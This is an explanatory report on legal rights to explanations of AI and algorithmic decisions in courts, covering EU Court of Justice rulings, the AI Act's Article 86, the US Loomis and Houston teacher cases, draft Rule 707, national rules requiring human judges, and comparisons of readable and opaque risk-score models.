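The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg has ruled on related questions, including in a 2006 case that did not involve AI. Spain had refused to admit two Algerians married to Spanish citizens solely because German authorities had entered alerts about them in a shared border database. The alerts gave no reasons. The Court held that Spain should first have used further information from Germany to check whether the two men posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat (C-503/03). *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a 2024 speech by a member of the Court, presents this as an early ruling on automatic decisions. A bare risk score resembles such an alert because it gives a conclusion without reasons. However, the ruling rests on the rules for families of EU citizens, so it does not bind a judge deciding on custody.

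*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022) deals directly with AI. Under an EU directive, airlines pass passengers' data to authorities, who screen it automatically for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The directive requires the screening criteria to be "pre-determined", and the Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective judicial remedy.

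The screening was also unreliable, as five out of six people it identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court therefore required a human to review every match, and gave that review priority over the computer's result. The authorities must also make sure that the person concerned can understand the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the person goes to court, the judges and, in principle, the person must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them.

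The ban on self-learning systems depends on the word "pre-determined" in one directive, so it does not extend to courts. It also would not literally cover a neural network that stops learning before use. The argument about remedies is broader, because a network that no longer changes can be as hard to understand as one that is still learning. A litigant could use that argument against a court's opaque system, but the court could reply that a rehearing from scratch is an effective remedy. The judgment does not address whether that would be enough.

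### What the GDPR requires people to be told

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids software from making decisions alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions based on a contract, a law or the person's consent, but the person must then have safeguards such as a right to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The two leading judgments on these articles are about credit scores.

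In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank refused a woman a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the data it had used and how it had weighted them. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, as banks did when they refused almost everyone with a poor score. Otherwise nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

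*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had found that she could not afford it. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, she received information describing a particularly high credit rating, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" and that its main purpose is to let them contest the decision. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, the explanation must set out concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles behind the actual result.

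A mathematical formula does not meet this requirement, because most people would not understand it. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, reads the judgment as meaning that people cannot demand the formula or the training data. If that is right, the rule protects people from incomprehensible answers but also keeps useful information from their experts. For instance, only someone with the formula's numbers could have noticed that the Dutch OxRec software gave drug problems the wrong weight.

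The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Richard de la Tour, had taken a somewhat different view. He thought the company need not disclose its algorithm, but should disclose its method, its criteria and their weights. For a model like OxRec, that would come close to disclosing the formula.

A company that considers the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. The Advocate General added that national law must not fix the result in advance.

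### The German rulings of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden must hear the cases again, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague.

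The reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. If a company's decision whether to do business with a person in fact depended on the score, SCHUFA must disclose its rating of each type of data, such as past payment defaults or the length of the person's credit history, and the relative weight of those ratings. The claimants had already received a risk rating for each type, so a list of ratings is apparently not enough. SCHUFA also cannot refuse by claiming in general terms that its method is a trade secret.

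But the judges doubted that the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers. No bank relies on that score, so it may not be a decision about anyone. The Dresden court now has to check each score separately.

The Federal Court also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers. A few weeks earlier, Janal (2026) had complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts were continuing "business as usual" despite the Luxembourg judgments. The Federal Court's criticism suggests she was at least partly right.

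The claimants received their letters from SCHUFA in 2023 and were still arguing about the explanation more than three years later. That delay may be tolerable in a dispute about credit, but a defendant in custody would probably be tried long before he learned how the software had calculated his score.

### Do these rules apply to courts?

Metikoš and Van Domselaar consider the GDPR's right poorly suited to courts. It covers only decisions that software makes alone, so in a courtroom it would apply only to "robot judges". The systems they describe assist human judges. Latvia's automated debt procedure, which started half a year after they published their paper, appears to meet the right's conditions because the order has legal effect, no judge assesses the claim, and a statute permits the automation.

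The customer with the €1,900 bill could therefore probably demand an explanation from a court that used such a procedure. If she had missed the warning, the explanation would be that the court sent it, 30 days passed, and she did not respond. She would learn from this that the court never considered her bank statement and that she should find out where the warning went, though it would not prove that she had paid.

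*SCHUFA* might extend the right to some decision aids. If a judge draws strongly on a score, the score could count as the automated decision, and whoever calculated it would have to explain it. But it would be hard to prove that the judge relied on it that much. In Dane County, Wisconsin, seeing a tool's recommendation made commissioners only slightly more likely to follow it, whereas the banks in *SCHUFA* refused almost everyone with a poor score. Someone assessed with OxRec might have a better argument, because the Dutch probation organisations sometimes encouraged staff to adopt its result, though an officer and then a judge still made their own decisions.

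The man in the burglary case faces a further obstacle because a separate law, Directive 2016/680, governs how police, prosecutors and criminal courts handle personal data in criminal matters. Like the GDPR, the directive restricts decisions by software alone, and its Article 11 guarantees at least a right to human intervention. It also entitles him, with exceptions, to see the data held about him, where he might discover his namesake's conviction. But its right of access omits the GDPR's phrase about "the logic involved". *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* interpret the GDPR, so he could rely on them only by analogy.

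The passenger data judgment is a more useful precedent for him because it is about fighting crime. BEUC also cites a later case involving the police, brought by the same Belgian organisation (C-333/22). In that case, the Court said that people need enough information to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court.

### Which court systems count as high-risk?

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the danger they pose and imposes the strictest duties on those it calls high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in law enforcement and the administration of justice, such as systems that help judges research and interpret the facts or the law.

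A judge's involvement does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that draft European Commission guidelines base the classification only on the system's intended purpose. Having a human check the output is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, and it does not exempt a system from the others.

The Act exempts listed systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Germany's OLGA, which sorts cases and finds information in files, might be exempt if it does no more than that. The case for exempting a system that drafts criminal verdicts, like the one in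 the Rotterdam pilot, would be much weaker. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so risk scores that involve profiling cannot be exempt.

### What Article 86 gives the person affected

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies when a deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

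This right suits the man in the burglary case better than the GDPR does, because it covers decisions that a human takes with the help of software. The judge would have to tell him whether the score changed the decision or only confirmed what the rest of the file showed. BEUC argues that courts should interpret Article 86 in light of *Dun & Bradstreet*, because both rights serve the same purpose. It also points out that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives someone the right.

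The wording of Article 86 may leave a gap like the one the Court closed in *SCHUFA*, because it covers a decision "taken by the deployer". In the Netherlands, the probation service uses OxRec, but a judge passes the sentence. On a literal reading, the probation service is the deployer but does not make the decision, and the judge who makes it may not be the deployer. A court could close this gap by treating the risk assessment as a decision, or by holding that a judge who relies on the score is also using the system, but neither solution is certain. Article 86 also allows EU and national law to create exceptions, which may matter in criminal cases.

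### Does Article 86 apply yet?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the delay covers systems used in law enforcement and the administration of justice.

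On a literal reading of the amended text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The version reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies the Act from that date, with a list of exceptions that does not mention Article 86. The relevant exception covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the same date.

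The opposite view is that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet, because it covers only "high-risk" systems and no system legally counts as high-risk. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, Section 1, so it does not apply to court systems until December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework" for high-risk systems. The arguments against this view are that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that a judge does not need technical standards to explain a decision.

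Article 111, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, probably makes the dispute irrelevant for now. If a high-risk system enters service before the postponed rules apply on 2 December 2027, the Act covers those who supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system that courts use today entered service before then, so even if Article 86 is formally in force, a defendant probably cannot rely on it against any of them.

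The wait could be much longer for older tools. An unchanged system intended for public authorities can remain outside the Act until 2 August 2030, when it must comply. The amending law extends this grace period to further copies of the same model, so a court could start using an old system in 2028 and still be covered by the grace period.

Two cases before the Court of Justice concern Article 86, but neither is likely to help litigants soon. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions from a court in Sofia, where a mobile phone company is suing a customer over charges that software calculated. The court wants to know, among other things, whether the customer may learn which algorithm produced the bill and whether judges may demand the source code. The other case is C-245/25. Both were pending in May 2026, when Smith wrote in *First EU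 AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither could succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet".

The Sofia court sent its questions in November 2024, about 20 months before the earliest date Article 86 could apply. Calculating phone bills is also not obviously a high-risk use. The Court of Justice could therefore answer the questions without addressing how judges must explain their own use of AI.

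### Can an explanation make things worse?

Metikoš worries that the right to an explanation may become a "procedural sedative" that calms people without helping them contest a decision. The organisation that made the decision writes the explanation and chooses what to include, and it has an interest in hiding its mistakes. With a complex model, several contradictory explanations may all look plausible, and nobody outside the organisation can check which one is true without technical information. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not include a right to an accurate one.

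The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires an account of how the organisation reached the actual result, so a plausible but invented explanation would break the law. But the person receiving it might never find out. The Austrian customer noticed that something was wrong only because the explanation contradicted the refusal. An invented explanation that said her rating was low would have matched the refusal.

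Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade secret procedure to cause delay, because data protection authorities are already overworked. He cites research showing that people can value a fair procedure even when it does not affect the outcome. A defendant who receives a polite and sensible explanation could therefore accept a score that he should have challenged.

A much stricter reading of the law would avoid the problem by barring courts from using any system that cannot provide a meaningful explanation. If people have a right to such an explanation, a court using that system could not fulfil its duty to give one. Metikoš suggests that Article 86 could become a requirement to use models that people can interpret directly, though he admits that this would take a radically different interpretation of the law. The passenger data judgment gives this idea some support, since the Court excluded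 a type of system partly because it was opaque.

The wording of Article 86 does not always go that far. Suppose the judge tells the man that she gave his score little weight and ordered custody because he had two convictions and no fixed address. She has described the role of the system and the main elements of her decision without knowing how the tool reached 55 per cent. But if she says the score was decisive, her explanation is hardly meaningful unless she can also say why the score was high. The case for a ban is therefore stronger the more a judge relies on an opaque system to justify the decision.

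## What have the United States and other countries decided?

Americans who challenge an unexplained score usually rely on due process, since they cannot use the EU's rights to an explanation. Courts have disagreed about what due process requires when a formula is secret. In 2016, a man in Wisconsin lost his challenge to the risk score in his sentencing report. In 2017, a judge in Texas let teachers continue a lawsuit over secret scores that could get them fired.

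### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still let the judge consider the shooting. The sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of pretrial misconduct, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. The judge cited the scores, ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

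Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how COMPAS weighs its factors. He also argued that the judge had sentenced him based on group data instead of treating him as an individual, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

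The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. In the majority opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) reasoned that Loomis had the same report as the judge, with a list of 21 questions and answers, so he could check whether the police had arrested him 12 times and argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

Checking the answers would not reveal a mistake in the calculation, such as the wrong weights in the Dutch OxRec software. Loomis could not have found such a mistake in COMPAS because he had no published formula to compare it with.

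The court partly accepted the argument about group data. COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, and a person who has never been violent can get a high score for violence. Bradley still thought that the score could help a judge who weighed it with everything else. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court approved the use of sex without knowing which was true, holding that it made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex.

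### The limits and warnings

The ruling forbids judges to use COMPAS scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn them that:

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
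- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

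(The developer himself had said that he did not design it for sentencing, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out.)

These limits are hard to follow. A judge may consider the score when assessing whether an offender can safely stay in the community, but may not use it to decide whether to send the offender to prison. For someone in Loomis's position, these are the same decision. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But considering a score is pointless unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and a sentence changed by the score relies on it.

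The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Loomis's lawyer did not dispute that other factors could support the sentence. Yet at sentencing the judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. Judges may not know how much a score influenced them, and they have an obvious reason to say it made no difference. Because a judge can nearly always point to other factors, few defendants could win under this approach.

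Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but called the court's limited understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief, but the court refused it over her dissent. She would have required sentencing judges to discuss on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any risk tool. Freeman's law review note *Algorithmic Injustice* goes further and argues that the court failed to protect due process at all.

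### The Houston teachers

The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, SAS software that compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas did not settle the case but let the main claim go forward. Under earlier case law, a public school teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error. Judge Stephen Smith found that the Houston teachers could not do so. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which never checked the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce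 them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the software than any teacher would have.

Mistakes were also difficult to correct. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's data would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. A teacher would therefore need the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

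Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a drug test detects a physical substance by an accepted method, while experts disagree about whether EVAAS measures good teaching.

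The judge did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers lost on their other claims, including one that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for decisions. The Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and the teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results. Smith wrote that teachers must be able to check a score's accuracy, but he meant only that they must be able to check whether SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. His ruling would not help a teacher whose score was calculated correctly but was still unfair to her.

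The case settled before trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that in October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Because of the settlement, no higher court reviewed Smith's reasoning, and other courts are free to reject it.

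### Why did Loomis lose when the teachers did not?

The best legal explanation for the different rulings is how much each score counted. In a footnote, Smith described COMPAS as a "non-determinative factor" in the Loomis case. Houston also argued that EVAAS was only one factor, but Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard a score that the district itself used to identify teachers for dismissal. The Wisconsin court had no such policy to consider, only a judge's assurance that the score was not determinative, and it examined that assurance far less sceptically than Smith examined Houston's argument.

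The teachers and Loomis also asked for different things. The teachers wanted the court to stop a policy, so they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs. Loomis wanted to reopen a sentence he had already received. Wisconsin gives sentencing judges wide discretion, and a defendant who claims a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

The courts gave a teacher's contract more protection from a secret formula than they gave a defendant's liberty. The legal reason is that a teacher with a continuing contract can keep her job unless the district has good cause to dismiss her, while Loomis had pleaded guilty to crimes for which he could lawfully have been sentenced to up to 17 and a half years. That gave the judge wide discretion, but it is a poor reason to let him use information that nobody in the courtroom could verify.

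The courts also disagreed about what it means to check a score. The Wisconsin court considered it enough that Loomis could see the answers and the result, whereas Smith wanted teachers to be able to confirm that the result followed from the data. Loomis's answers concerned his own life, while a teacher's score depended on pupils she had never met, but he could not have confirmed that his score followed from his answers either.

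Smith's standard does not necessarily require an explanation. Even if nobody knew why a neural network produced a score, the network could come close to meeting the standard if an independent expert could run the exact version on the correct data and get the same score. A rerun would catch wrong data or a tampered result, but it would repeat any fault in the software.

### Rule 707 and proof of reliability

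American federal courts already test the reliability of expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It is less clear what happens when there is no expert, for example when a witness reports a face recognition match but only pressed the button. A committee of judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707 to deal with this. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the revised text. Whoever offers the AI output would have to show that, more likely than not, it:

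1. will help the judge or jury,
2. is based on sufficient facts or data,
3. comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

Under the draft's commentary, a court should usually find that a party relying on a system nobody can explain has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The draft does not define a low error rate.

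The court would also ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether someone independent has evaluated the system, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the tests resembled the actual use. The last question can be decisive. Suppose that a face recognition system wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. If the police compare a crime scene photo with a single suspect, a false match is unlikely. If they search a database of a million people, they should expect about 100 false matches. A validation study that found this error rate would be good evidence of reliability for the first use but nearly worthless for the second.

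Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. After public comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not recommend it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years away from taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, the next body in the process, sent the draft back for further study in June. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

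Some commenters on the draft rule said there was not yet a problem for it to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to leave out experts. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

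The rule would not have helped Loomis, because it covers evidence at trial in federal courts. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the Wisconsin court declined to consider whether COMPAS would pass the usual test for scientific evidence. The rule also would not cover software that a judge uses to research or draft a ruling, since no party offers that output as evidence.

### Rules that keep a human judge

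England, Brazil, China and the Indian state of Kerala have focused on who makes the decision. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, commits the courts to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement guides the senior judges and officials who introduce and supervise the tools. Separate guidance for individual judges, last updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It does not generally require them to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party may never learn that a judge used AI.

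Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Judges may use AI to help draft decisions, but they must review the text and remain fully responsible for it. They can choose whether to mention the AI in the decision, but the court's internal system must record its use for monitoring and possible audits. The resolution also bans systems that predict reoffending from people's personality or behaviour as a basis for judicial decisions. A Brazilian judge therefore could not use a score like Loomis's to justify a sentence, even if it were well validated.

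In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court ruled out AI judges, no matter how advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only for reference, and they are responsible for the decision. Users can decline help from AI or stop using it at any time. Courts that introduce an AI product must describe its functions, performance and limits in an understandable way. This description covers what the product generally does, but not what part it played in a particular judgment.

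The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 applies only to the lower courts of that Indian state. As written, it is the strictest of the four. Judges may not use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, and they bear full responsibility for what they issue. Courts must also record every use of AI, including which tool they used and how a person checked the output.

A rule that a human must decide gives a litigant someone to address, but it cannot ensure that the judge thinks independently. A judge who approves an AI draft after a quick glance has still formally made the decision. The records that Brazil and Kerala require could help expose this, but their main purpose is to monitor the courts, and a litigant would still need a way to see them.

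### When a judge allegedly leaves the decision to AI

A litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI for a ruling in his case. Judges are normally immune from such lawsuits, but he argued that a ruling without human thought was not a "judicial act" and that she had lost her authority by delegating the decision.

On 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*. She reasoned, in a passage Eugene Volokh quotes in *Reason*, that issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge and that immunity covers even wrong or malicious rulings. The litigant had cited no authority for the claim that the judge being sued clearly lacked jurisdiction. Navarro did not decide whether that judge had used AI, because the litigant would have lost either way.

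She also did not decide whether a ruling made entirely by AI is valid. Volokh notes that the litigant can still raise his objection in a state appeal, ask a higher state court to order the state judge to act properly, or start disciplinary proceedings. Discipline might punish the state judge but would not by itself change the ruling. An appeal could change it, but the litigant might first have to prove that the state judge used AI, and an AI-written order can look just like any other. If the order was also legally sound, the appeal court would have to decide whether a party is still entitled to a human decision.

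### What each route offers a litigant

The routes help different people. The table applies them to the man with a risk score of 55 per cent and the customer whom a court has wrongly ordered to pay €1,900.

| Route | The man with the risk score | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The list of inputs can reveal a namesake's conviction, but he needs the formula to find a wrong weight | She can learn that the court never received her proof of payment |
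| Proof of reliability | He may be able to keep out a badly tested score, if the rules of evidence apply | A low error rate does not show whether she paid |
| Human decision-maker | He can argue that the score deserves little weight, but the judge may follow it anyway | A judge can read her bank statement |
| Appeal | A higher court may defer to the first judge's discretion | A higher court can correct the order if she appeals in time and it accepts her evidence |

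Requiring proof of reliability has an advantage the table does not show. It puts the burden on whoever wants to use the output, so the man would not have to find a fault in software he has never seen. In Wisconsin, the burden was on Loomis, and the missing validation study led only to a warning in the report.

The customer gains most from a judge who takes a fresh look at her case, but the man needs more than one way to contest his score. Arguing with the judge about it is worth little until he can see his inputs and an independent expert can verify the calculation. The Houston settlement also covered teachers who had never complained, because the district stopped using the scores for everyone.

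## Should courts use only systems that can be explained?

Eric Loomis could check his answers to the COMPAS questions but not the calculation, which the company kept secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts should use models that people can read in full for decisions this serious. She opposes using secret calculations or opaque systems with an explanation attached.

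An explanation of an opaque system is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that if the simple model matched the original in every case, the court could use it instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one defendant in ten. Even full agreement would not show that the explanation describes how the original works, because it can reach the same results from different facts. Criminal history and age correlate with race in the American data, so a model could imitate a risk score quite well by using race, even if the score itself never uses it.

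Explanation software also has faults. While working on *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers found that the obvious way of reading the output of LIME, an explanation tool, inverted every explanation. They now guard against this by running LIME on a model whose behaviour they already know. A defence lawyer who received the inverted explanation would not have had that check.

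Complicated tools also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99^130). With three inputs, only 3 per cent would.

### A scoring rule that fits on a card

Readable risk scores are much older than machine learning. Rudin mentions one from 1928 that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable rule can be unjust, but anyone who reads it can see the injustice.

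Modern methods choose the points from data. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, a study Rudin co-wrote, published this rule for Broward County, Florida. It estimates the chance of a new charge within two years:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 |
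| Any charge in the last three years | 1 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points)), which gives 12 per cent for no points, 27 for one, 50 for two and 73 for three. RiskSLIM, the software that produced the rule, searches directly for small whole numbers that give accurate probabilities. According to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), the older practice of rounding a model's weights can spoil its calibration in ways that are hard to repair.

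Suppose police charge a 30-year-old woman with shoplifting, and her record shows four earlier misdemeanour charges, the latest from two years ago. She gets three points, which means a risk of 73 per cent. She then notices that the latest charge belongs to someone else, and that her own are all more than three years old. She can work out the correct score without an expert. With that charge removed, she has three earlier charges, none of them recent, so she keeps only the point for her age and her risk falls to 27 per cent.

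She can also challenge the rule itself. It counts charges that never led to a conviction, which Wang and colleagues admit could be a problem in bail decisions because the person may not have committed those crimes. The age limit is also crude, because it changes the estimated risk far more than a person's behaviour changes in a day. For a defendant with three points, the estimate drops from 73 to 50 per cent on turning 32.

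The judge can see that the rule ignores how serious the current charge is, and can consider that separately. Rudin writes that COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and suspects that many judges do not know about the omission.

However, nobody can tell from reading the rule whether 73 per cent is the right figure, so the court still needs a calibration test on local data. The corresponding rule for Kentucky ignores age and gives one point each for reaching two, three and five earlier arrests. When Wang and colleagues applied models of this type from Broward County to people in Kentucky, the AUC was 0.649, compared with 0.704 for models built on Kentucky data.

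### Do readable models predict worse?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her best-known example is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which had error rates similar to those of COMPAS in Broward County. This shows that COMPAS's 130 inputs added little accuracy, but it is a weak test of whether readable models can match unreadable ones, because Rudin herself thinks COMPAS would be readable if the company published it.

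Wang and colleagues made a harder comparison, with modern opaque methods. The table gives the AUC for predicting any reoffending within two years.

| Model | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point rule (a different one in each place) | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| XGBoost (opaque) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
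| COMPAS | 0.631 | not tested |

An explainable boosting machine draws a graph for each factor and for some pairs of factors, then adds up the values. XGBoost combines many decision trees. The Broward figures come from only 1,954 people, so the small differences there may be due to chance. The Kentucky data cover about 250,000 people, so they are the better guide.

There, the rule that fits on a card loses some accuracy, while the larger readable model loses very little. But the larger model is readable mainly to a patient expert. Its graphs can also rise and fall, so one more conviction may lower the score.

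Newer results are mostly similar. Singh and Castillo compared a points system with CatBoost, an opaque method that an outside audit had recommended for Catalonia's prisons. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. The points system reached 70.0 per cent and CatBoost 70.7, while the tool the prisons use reached 55.3. Better data improved the predictions much more than using an opaque method did. The prisons' tool is a logistic regression, also a fairly simple model, but its developers had trained it on far less data.

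*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* seems to give the opposite result, with an opaque method reaching 73.7 per cent accuracy and logistic regression 65.6 per cent. But most of that gap came from the choice of simple model, since linear discriminant analysis, also a simple method, reached 71.5 per cent in the same test.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* does report a small loss of accuracy from using a readable model, which had an AUC of 0.900 compared with 0.917 for the opaque one. The researchers also found that their explanations kept most of the opaque model's predictive power, and they consider an opaque model with such explanations a good combination. This answers Rudin on accuracy but not on faithfulness, since an explanation can predict well from facts the model did not use.

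*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports almost no loss in performance across 55 datasets for a system that shows how much weight each earlier case had in a prediction. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so a defendant could find out which earlier offenders counted against him but not why the system treated him as similar to them.

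Very high accuracy figures for opaque models deserve suspicion. In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies of opaque models, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. They rated 31 at high risk of bias, and only three had tested a model on data from another place or time. Half of the models were built on data with fewer than ten violent people per variable, though such methods need more than 20. With so few, a model can learn the peculiarities of its sample. The reviewers, who include OxRec's co-developer Seena Fazel, recommend opaque methods only for highly complex data.

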